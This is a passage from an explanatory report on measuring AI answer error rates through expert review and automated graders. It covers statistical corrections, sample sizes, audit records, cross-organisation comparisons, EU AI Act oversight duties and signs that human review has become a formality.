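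Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched files about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average, they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, which probably made the searches look successful. Experts reviewing an AI service's outputs can make the same mistake if they confirm most of the flags they see and conclude that the screen catches most errors.

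The result of an elusion test depends on which documents count as discarded. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over a portable neck fan in which an order required the plaintiff to redo part of its search and run an elusion test. The sample had to include both documents that matched no search term and documents that matched one but that reviewers had marked as not relevant. Including the second group tests the reviewers as well as the search. For the same reason, ACEDS warns that sampling only unreviewed documents can make recall look too high. A contract service can do the same by having a second expert re-read some of the answers the first one passed.

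A low elusion rate can also be misleading, because the screen may still miss most of the serious errors. If reviewers check 100 unflagged answers and find no serious errors, the service can say that at most 3% of unflagged answers contain one. At that limit, there would be 255 errors in the unflagged answers and 161 in the flagged ones, so the screen would catch only 39% of the total. After 300 reviews with no serious errors, the screen would catch 65% in the worst case.

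Stated margins of error cause similar confusion. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) mentions an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, the size that gives a margin of 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that describing a sample by its margin of error wrongly implies that estimates of recall are equally precise. For example, suppose a search finds 10,000 relevant documents and discards a million others. If 24 of 2,399 sampled discards are relevant, the search probably missed between 6,700 and 14,800 relevant documents. Recall could then be anywhere from 40% to 60%, even though the sample's stated margin is 2 percentage points.

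### Using the grader's scores on every answer

The estimates so far have used only the answers that experts read, but the automated grader has scored all 10,000. It flagged 756 of them (7.6%) as having a serious error, when only 200 actually do. Two well-known methods can correct the grader's rate.

**Prediction-powered inference** measures how far the grader's rate is from the experts' rate on the same answers, and subtracts the difference. In 500 answers drawn at random from the whole week, the grader reports about 38 errors and experts find about 10, so the grader's rate is 5.6 points too high. Subtracting that from 7.6% gives 2.0%. In general:

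estimate = grader's rate on the other answers − average of (grader's verdict − expert's verdict) on the expert sample

where a verdict is 1 for a serious error and 0 otherwise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance, which is the square of the standard error. It can be written as:

variance = p(1 − p) ÷ n + (d − (p − θ)²) ÷ m

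Here p is the grader's rate, θ is the true error rate, d is the share of answers on which the grader and the expert disagree, n is the number of answers with only a grade, and m is the number with both a grade and an expert review. The first term shrinks as the grader scores more answers, which costs little. The second shrinks only with more expert reviews or a better grader.

**Correction by sensitivity and specificity** works backwards from the grader's known mistakes. Specificity is the share of good answers that the grader passes, here 94%. Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests:

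estimate = (grader's rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 84%, this gives (0.0756 + 0.94 − 1) ÷ (0.84 + 0.94 − 1), which is also 2.0%.

Both corrections give the right answer on average, but they differ in precision. The table applies the published variance formulas to the running example, with 500 random expert reviews in each case.

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
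|---|---|
| Experts alone | 0.63 |
| Prediction-powered | 1.12 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.57 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 1.42 |

In their basic form, both corrections give much worse estimates than ignoring the grader. Serious errors are rare, so most of the grader's reports are false alarms, and the corrections mostly consist of subtracting them. The second method is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the service assumed that the grader wrongly failed 5% of good answers instead of 6%, the estimate would be 3.2%, and at 7% it would be 0.7%. The earlier test of the grader on 200 answers was too small to measure the rate this precisely, since 9 false alarms in 150 good answers are compatible with any rate from about 3% to 11%.

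The tuned version gives the grader less weight:

estimate = experts' rate + λ × (grader's rate on the other answers − grader's rate on the expert sample)

The analyst chooses λ to minimise the variance. With λ at 0 the grader has no influence, and with λ at 1 the formula is the same as the basic one. The best value here is about 0.21, which makes sense because only 22% of the grader's reports are real.

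Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes/no verdicts and large samples, the tuned prediction-powered estimate is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. They also prove that the basic version is always more precise than correcting for sensitivity and specificity, unless the grader is perfect. They tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two AI answers. With a tenth of the votes used as labels, the 90% confidence intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for the tuned version and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for the sensitivity and specificity correction. But a standard formula gives widths of about 0.24 to 0.26 from those labels alone, so these fairly weak graders seem to have added no precision.

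The formulas above assume a purely random expert sample. For a targeted one, Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, use a version that includes the inclusion probability. Every answer starts with the grader's score. A reviewed answer then gets a correction:

corrected score = grader's score + (expert's verdict − grader's score) ÷ inclusion probability

The estimated error rate is the average score over all answers. For example, if the grader gives a flagged answer a 70% chance of a serious error and an expert finds none, the correction removes 0.7 × 3.75, or about 2.6 errors, from the week's total. Kim recommends the same kind of estimator. Because the service sets the inclusion probabilities itself, the estimate stays valid however bad the grader is, though a worse grader makes it less precise.

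The correction is needed even when a grader agrees closely with experts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates a student using a grader that favours long answers to compare two versions of an AI feedback tool. The new version is better but writes shorter feedback. The grader agrees closely with human labels (an intraclass correlation of 0.83), yet it scores the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one on a 25-point scale. After correction, the new version is 1.43 points ahead, close to the true gain of 1.5.

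### When the corrections fail

The accuracy of a correction depends on how closely the answers that experts labelled match the answers the service wants to measure. Suppose the service reuses last month's expert labels, and a new model raises the true error rate from 2% to 5%. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags 9.9% of answers as errors. Prediction-powered inference subtracts last month's overestimate of 5.6 points and gives 4.3%, which is too low. The correction by sensitivity and specificity still gives 5.0%.

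Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer the second method for this reason. The second method can also use labels from a separate test set with extra errors, whereas prediction-powered inference needs a random sample or known inclusion probabilities. To get the narrowest interval, Lee and colleagues recommend collecting more labels for the kind of answer that is more common, and for the kind the grader misjudges more often. When serious errors are rare, most labels should therefore go to good answers, because the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate.

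But the second method depends on the grader making the same mistakes on the new model's answers as on the old one's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where this assumption fails. On biology questions from a public test, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind (95% confidence interval 19 to 49 points), compared with 13 points behind in the uncorrected grades.

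The error was so large because the method divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, so a J of 0.1 makes any mistake ten times larger. J was 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers, barely better than guessing, and 0.38 for Qwen's. Tuned prediction-powered estimates, with separate labels for each model, ranked the models correctly but also got the gap wrong, putting it at about 14 points.

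Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before comparing corrected scores. A large difference can reveal a problem with the comparison, but a small one doesn't rule it out. On mathematics questions, the difference in J could have been due to chance, and the two models were almost equally accurate. Correcting their scores with shared error rates still put Gemma 9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

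A service that changes its model should therefore draw a new random sample for experts to review and recalculate the correction from it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the failure rate together with the grader's two error rates, and extends the method to separate groups of inputs. This extension would suit a service whose grader makes different mistakes on flagged and unflagged answers.

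Even with fresh labels, correcting a grader's estimate is less likely to help when errors are rare. Lee and colleagues worked out when a correction based on the grader's sensitivity and specificity beats using the same number of expert labels alone, assuming unlimited graded answers. A grader that is right on 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones helps only when the true error rate is between 17% and 83%. At an error rate of 2%, it would have to be right on about 98% of both. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for beating expert labels alone, though GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark.

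### How many expert reviews are enough

Kim's sample-size formula gives the number of expert reviews a service needs if it also grades many answers automatically. Rearranged, it is:

reviews needed = n* × (1 − R²) ÷ (1 − R² × n* ÷ N)

In this formula, n* is the number of reviews needed for the desired precision without a grader, and N is the number of answers the grader scores, including those that experts also read. R² is the squared correlation between the grader's scores and the experts'. It ranges from 0 for a useless grader to 1 for a perfect one.

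In Kim's example, an organisation wants the precision of 200 expert reviews, R² is 0.7 and the grader scores 2,000 answers. The organisation needs 200 × 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.07), or about 65 expert reviews. Grading 20,000 answers would reduce that by only four, because the number of reviews can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here, however many answers the grader scores.

An R² of 0.7 is hard to reach when errors are rare. The grader in the running example catches 84% of serious errors, but its R² is only about 0.17, so matching the precision of 500 random expert reviews would still take about 418 expert reviews. To reach 0.7 with the same sensitivity, the grader would have to cut its false alarms from 6% of good answers to about 0.3%. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a grader is worth using if its R² is at least about 0.4, where it increases the value of each expert label by roughly half,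 and not worth using below about 0.2.

An easy way to improve the estimate is to keep the grader's probabilities instead of reducing them to yes or no. Wang and Li compared the two on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, using three models. With the direct correction, probabilities lowered the estimation error in all nine comparisons, by 3% to 21%. They were estimating differences between groups of texts, not overall error rates, but the reason probabilities helped should apply to both. If a grader gives one answer a 55% chance of error and another 99%, recording both as "fail" discards useful information.

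Kim also considers giving more reviews to the types of judgment on which the grader does badly. Performance can vary widely between criteria. For empathic communication, Kumar and colleagues found agreement between graders and experts ranging from 0.17 to 0.86. The savings from this approach are modest in Kim's comparisons. The largest is 12.9%, when R² is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, and it falls to just over 2% when R² is 0.6 and 0.3. A poor split, however, can greatly increase the number of reviews needed. In one of Kim's examples, it takes 195 reviews to reach the precision that the best split reaches with 94.

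Kim's calculation assumes that experts' scores vary equally in every group, but they vary by different amounts in flagged and unflagged answers. In the running example, splitting 500 reviews into 200 flagged and 300 unflagged answers gives about the same precision as 890 random reviews. When errors are rare, using a good screen to choose the sample can therefore improve the estimate more than using a grader's scores does.

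If a small pilot overestimates R², the plan will include too few reviews. If the organisation in Kim's example plans for an R² of 0.7 but the true value is 0.5, its 65 reviews will give the precision of about 126 reviews instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value or trying a range of values.

The formula also assumes samples large enough to give stable averages. Arawjo's software does not calculate corrected statistics from fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises at least 30 for each version compared. Those numbers are far too low for rare errors. If 2% of answers contain a serious error, a random sample of 30 will contain none 55% of the time, and the correction will then have no data on the errors that the grader misses. A better rule for a service is to review enough answers, or target them well enough, to expect at least ten errors in the expert sample.

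*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of labels needed to estimate how well a grader agrees with people. It draws 20 random sets of answers and has people label only the set in which the grader's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with those models across all the answers. This needed 32.5% fewer labels than random selection, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be right on average. The method also doesn't estimate an error rate, so a service shouldn't use such a set in place of its random sample.

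### Mistakes by experts and choices by analysts

All these methods treat the experts' verdicts as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people have already settled their disagreements, and Kim acknowledges that the formula doesn't account for unreliable reviewers. But experts do miss things. Grossman and Cormack cite two studies of legal review in which people found, on average, 59% and 50% of the relevant documents, respectively.

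Hidden anchor answers can help correct for errors the panel misses. If the panel catches 80% of the serious errors in its anchors, it would report about 34 of the 43 errors in the flagged sample. Weighting those gives 128 errors, and dividing by 0.8 gives 160. The same division raises the limit from the rule of three from 255 to about 320 errors. The adjustment assumes that errors in the anchors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier to spot, the corrected rate will still be too low.

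False alarms by experts matter most among unflagged answers. If reviewers wrongly fail 1% of good answers, the 100 unflagged reviews will produce about one false alarm a week, which weighting will count as 85 errors. A second expert should therefore check every serious error reported among unflagged answers before it enters the estimate. This takes little time, since there will usually be at most one a week.

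The result can also change with the analyst's choice of grader model, instructions and threshold for a "fail", all of which have reasonable alternatives. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured the effect of such choices by repeating 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the uncorrected labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. Where no effect existed, an analyst could still find a "significant" one for 94.4% of the hypotheses by choosing among the models and a few reworded prompts.

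Baumann and colleagues also found that using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when analysts mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. The models are now old and the study concerned differences between groups, such as political parties, but a team running an AI service faces the same temptation. If it wants to release a new model, it could try ten versions of the grader's instructions and report the one that finds the fewest errors.

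The service should finalize the grader's version, instructions and threshold, as well as the estimator and the sampling plan, before experts label the week's sample. Arawjo adds that nobody should adjust the grader, even informally, using labels that the correction will later use. A grader tuned on those labels makes fewer mistakes on the labeled outputs than on the rest, so the correction comes out too small. To improve the grader, the service can set aside a random part of the expert labels and leave them out of the estimate.

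## Keeping records that another organisation can check

There are three ways to check a finished review, and a review can pass one and fail the others. An auditor can *reconstruct* each decision from the records, the same team can *repeat* the review and compare the results, or another organisation can try to *reproduce* the result with its own experts.

Being able to reconstruct a review matters most after a complaint. Suppose an expert passed the answer that said email notice was enough, a client followed it, and the contract renewed for another year. The auditor needs to find out whether the reviewer overlooked clause 21, never saw it, or used a rubric with no criterion on how to deliver notice, because each fault has a different remedy.

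A repeat review should use the same answers, because two samples differ by chance even if the reviewers are perfectly consistent. It should also compare individual verdicts, not just totals. If 43 of the answers contain serious errors and the panel catches 80% each time, it will find about 34 in both rounds. But if its misses are random, it will catch only about 28 of the same errors both times, so about a dozen verdicts will have changed even though the totals match.

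Reproduction is the hardest test, but it can expose a bad convention that the whole panel shares.

### What to record

| Record | What to keep | Tests it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt version | Dated version, instructions and settings | Reconstruct, reproduce |
| Answer | Exact text, with the user's question | All three |
| Evidence shown | What the model saw, what the reviewer saw, and when any AI advice appeared | All three |
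| Rubric version | Criteria, worked examples and rulings | All three |
| Reviewer | Code, qualifications and date of last training | Reconstruct, reproduce |
| First scores | Each reviewer's verdict on each criterion, before discussion | All three |
| Adjudication | Who decided, the final verdict and the reason | Reconstruct |
| Inclusion probability | The probability, the list of all answers it was drawn from and the random seed | Repeat, reproduce |
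| Automated grader version | Model, instructions, threshold and raw scores | All three |
| Later corrections | New verdict, date and reason, next to the old verdict | Reconstruct |

The service has to save the answer itself, because running the same model again may produce a different one. With the random seed (the number that starts the software's random draw), the sampling program and the full list of answers, an outsider can redraw the sample and confirm that nobody swapped out awkward answers.

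Many systems overwrite reviewers' first scores once the reviewers agree. Without those scores, nobody can calculate how reliable a single reviewer is. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* lists the routine omission of uncertainty and spread as one of four main problems in current practice.

Software should fill in most of the record. If experts spent one minute per answer typing in version numbers, a panel reviewing 500 answers a week would lose more than eight hours.

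Poor records are common in research. For *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues looked for published human evaluations of language software that other teams could repeat. Only 13% of the papers were practical to repeat and had enough information, even after the team asked the original researchers for details. All but one of the experiments they then selected had flaws that made repeating them questionable. Few of these evaluations resembled expert review of professional advice, but records of such reviews would probably lack the same details.

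### Confidential answers and anonymous reviewers

A complete record contains clients' contracts or patients' histories, so the service can't publish it. It makes sense to let only auditors see the full record and to prepare a smaller set of altered answers to share.

In the Ghent project, Deschepper and colleagues altered the records of deceased patients. A physician removed everything that identified the patient, shifted the dates and changed some clinical details, such as which side of the body was affected. A senior physician then checked that the treatment still made sense for its date. The hospital's ethics committee approved the procedure, and its data protection officer was consulted. They rated the remaining privacy risk as low, though the team acknowledges that no method removes it entirely.

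Alterations can also change which verdict is correct. If someone changes the termination date in a contract from 31 December to 30 June but leaves "30 September" in an answer that depended on the original date, a correct answer becomes a serious error. An expert should therefore re-score every altered answer before it becomes an anchor.

When documents are too sensitive to share even after alteration, the outside experts can work on the service's premises under a confidentiality agreement and take away only the verdicts.

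The record should also protect reviewers, who will avoid unusual verdicts if managers use individual scores to discipline people. It should identify reviewers by code, with the key stored separately and available only to an auditor or a named manager. Even with codes, a description such as "shipping law, 20 years' experience" identifies the reviewer on a panel with one shipping lawyer, so a shared file should use broader categories.

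### When two organisations report different error rates

Suppose organisation A reports serious errors in 4% of its answers and organisation B reports them in 7%, so A looks safer. The two then exchange anchor answers, and both panels review the same 200 without knowing whose model wrote them. A's panel fails 12 (6%) and B's fails 20 (10%).

B's panel fails 20 ÷ 12, or 1.67, times as many of the same answers. If it had also reviewed A's ordinary answers, it would probably have reported about:

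4% × 1.67 = 6.7%

That is nearly B's own 7%, so a difference in strictness could explain almost the whole gap. (The odds method used earlier to compare two reviewers gives 6.8%.)

This inference assumes that the panels differ as much on everyday answers as on the shared ones. The inference could fail if the shared set contained many borderline cases and A's usual work contained few. It also assumes that each panel used its normal rubric and took its normal care. Having both panels use the same rubric would be better for comparing the reviewers, but it would remove any part of the gap that comes from differences between the two rubrics.

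The factor of 1.67 is also uncertain, and how uncertain depends on whether the panels failed the same answers:

| | All 12 of A's fails are among B's 20 | Only 6 fails in common |
|---|---|---|
| Failed by A alone | 0 | 6 |
| Failed by B alone | 8 | 14 |
| Rate B's panel would report for A's answers | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.7% to 9.5% | 3.8% to 11.7% |

(The intervals treat A's 4% as exact.)

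With full overlap, B's panel is almost certainly stricter. With only six answers in common, the difference in totals could be due to chance, and the larger problem is that the panels disagree about which answers are dangerous. The organisations therefore need to exchange verdicts on individual answers as well as totals.

The comparison so far doesn't show which panel is right. Suppose independent experts judge the 200 answers and find 18 serious errors. If A's panel caught 11 of them and raised one false alarm, while B's caught 17 and raised three, A's low rate mostly reflects missed errors. If there were only 12 serious errors, and B's panel caught them all but raised eight false alarms, B's rate is too high. A difference in "strictness" could describe either case, but clients are at much greater risk in the first.

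### What laboratories already do

Medical and industrial laboratories have made such comparisons for decades, under the name *proficiency testing*. An independent provider sends the same material to many laboratories and compares each laboratory's measurement with a reference value. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 requires providers to ensure that samples are uniform and stable, keep participants' results confidential and make it hard for participants to collude.

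A common way to score a laboratory is:

z = (laboratory's result − reference value) ÷ allowed spread

By convention, a z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one below −3 or above 3 calls for action. Suppose ten organisations review the 200 shared answers, with a reference fail rate of 8% and an allowed spread of 1.5 percentage points. Organisation A's fail rate of 6% gives a z of −1.3 and B's 10% gives 1.3, so both are satisfactory. A panel that failed 13% of the answers would score 3.3 and would have to investigate.

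Review panels should adapt this score before using it, because a panel could fail 8% of the answers and score a perfect zero even if it failed the wrong ones. The provider should therefore score missed errors and false alarms separately. Reference values are also weaker for review panels, because a laboratory can often trace a concentration to a physical standard, whereas deciding whether an answer should pass usually depends on other experts' judgment.

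Two rules for American clinical laboratories are worth copying. Staff must test the provider's samples the same way as patients' samples, and laboratories may not discuss their results with one another before the reporting deadline. A panel that gave the shared answers to its best reviewers and allowed them extra time would learn little about its ordinary work.

### Joint tests by national AI institutes

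The closest real exercises are the joint tests that government AI safety institutes run through an international network. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the first two took place in November 2024 and February 2025, and a third covered AI agents.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on an exercise with nine participants, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK. Singapore's institute tested two open models, both now old, in ten languages. An automated grader judged whether each answer was safe, and each institute then had people check the verdicts in one to three languages. The people and the grader disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin, but on no more than about 5% in four other languages.

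These figures can't show whether the Japanese reviewers were stricter than the others. The grader may have been worse at Japanese, or the Japanese answers may have been harder to judge. If all the institutes had scored the same few dozen answers in a language they could all read, the results would have helped separate these explanations.

The exercise also shows how two organisations can disagree without either being wrong. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's reviewers pointed out that the poem has been out of copyright there since 2016. It is still protected in the UK, where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death. Shared anchors therefore need to state which country's law applies.

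*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises the division of labour. Kenya's institute judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but it didn't choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. Kenya's work therefore contributed to Singapore's test rather than independently checking it. The third exercise had a similar structure, although *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) notes that France and Korea also ran their own variations.

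A later study, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), came closer to independent reproduction. The Singaporean and Korean institutes tested three AI agents on the same 12 office tasks, such as handling a refund without revealing private notes about the customer. Each institute designed six of the tasks and built its own testing software, but both used the same grader and criteria. The table shows how often the agents completed a task with no mistakes and no leaks.

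| Tasks designed by | Agent | Singapore's test | Korea's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 10 of 60 (17%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| Singapore | B | 35 of 60 (58%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| Singapore | C | 14 of 60 (23%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| Korea | A | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Korea | B | 20 of 55 (36%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Korea | C | 10 of 52 (19%) | 11 of 60 (18%) |

Baek and colleagues emphasise how hard it was to reproduce results, and agent B's result on Singapore's tasks supports them. But in each of the other five pairs, the two results are within five percentage points of each other. Part of the remaining gap arises because Singapore excluded 17 runs that hit a step limit, while Korea excluded none. If those 17 count as failures, Singapore's figures for the Korean tasks become 20%, 33% and 17%, compared with Korea's 20%, 32% and 18%. Readers can work this out only because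 both institutes published the number of runs behind each percentage.

Similar overall results can still hide differences. On the Korean tasks, agent C had almost the same share of flawless runs in Singapore's test as in Korea's, but it met 90% of the criteria for correct work in Singapore's test and 74% in Korea's.

None of these exercises had expert panels from two organisations review the same AI answers. People checked only a tenth of the runs in the Singaporean and Korean study, and the five organisations in the Ghent study worked as one panel with one manual. There is therefore little evidence that one organisation can reproduce another's expert review.

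### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but its main requirements on oversight and records cover only "high-risk" systems. These include systems that sort job applications, score people's credit or prioritise emergency patients. A service that explains private contracts to clients would probably not count as high-risk.

Three articles matter most here:

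- *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it works.
- Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, override its output and stop it.
- Article 26 covers "deployers", the organisations that use the system. As the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out, they must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

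None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by those dates are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

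The technical standards that would help organisations comply are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

| | Required by these articles for high-risk systems | Good practice for any service |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Automatic record of events, normally kept for at least six months | Reviewers' verdicts and sampling records too, kept until outcomes are known |
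| Reviewers | Competence, training, authority and support | An admission test and hidden anchors |
| Who checked a result | Named in the log only for remote biometric identification | A reviewer code for every verdict |
| Monitoring | According to the provider's instructions | An error rate with its uncertainty |
| Outside comparison | Not required | Shared anchors, perhaps once a year |

Six months can be too short a time to keep records. A client who receives bad advice in January about giving notice on a contract may not discover the mistake until the contract renews the following year. But data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. A service should therefore base the retention period on how long errors take to surface, and delete names and other unneeded details much earlier.

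American and British guidance is less specific about records. The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that organisations define, assess and document human oversight, and that people who didn't build the system help to assess it. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. If such a decision significantly affects someone, they can contest it and ask for human intervention.

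Some sector regulators have much stricter rules on records. The US Food and Drug Administration's rules on electronic records, known as Part 11, require a time-stamped audit trail, and changes must not obscure earlier entries. Part 11 covers only records that the agency's other rules require, such as many of those from drug trials, but any service could follow the same principle by keeping the original verdict next to the corrected one.

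### When review becomes a formality

These records can be complete even when the review was careless. A reviewer who clicks "pass" every ten seconds still leaves a qualified person's code on every line.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs usually cover inputs, outputs and errors, so they can miss the many failures that come from how people and the system share the work. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes a similar criticism of the organisational charts that many teams offer as proof of oversight. Better proof would include who the reviewer was, what they had the authority to decide, and what should have prompted them to step in.

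Several figures can show whether reviewers are really checking:

| Figure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Hidden anchors caught | Far below the panel's usual 80% |
| Time per answer | Too short to read the answer, let alone the evidence |
| Grader's reports of serious errors that reviewers confirm | Far above the share known to be real, which was 22% in the running example |
| Disagreement between independent first scores | Close to zero, although reviewers often differed in the pilot |
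| "Fail" verdicts that led to action | Many with no correction, warning to the client or repair |

The pass rate is not on the list because it reveals little. Suppose a reviewer passes all 100 answers in a week, including 95 random unflagged answers and five anchors that each contain a serious error. There is about a 64% chance that the 95 contain no serious errors, so passing them is unremarkable. But a reviewer who normally catches 80% of serious errors would miss the errors in all five anchors only about once in 3,000 weeks.

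The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, warns in its AI guidance that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they really assessed its output, their decisions may legally count as solely automated. Reviewers may agree often because they are careless or because the system is usually right, and the test with planted wrong advice can help show which is the case.

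Most of these figures are easy to manipulate once reviewers know about them. Reviewers who know they are being timed can leave the page open, and those with a target for overruling the AI can reject a few good answers. Results on hidden anchors are harder to fake. Someone outside the panel should choose the anchors and report the results directly to the person with the authority to stop the service.
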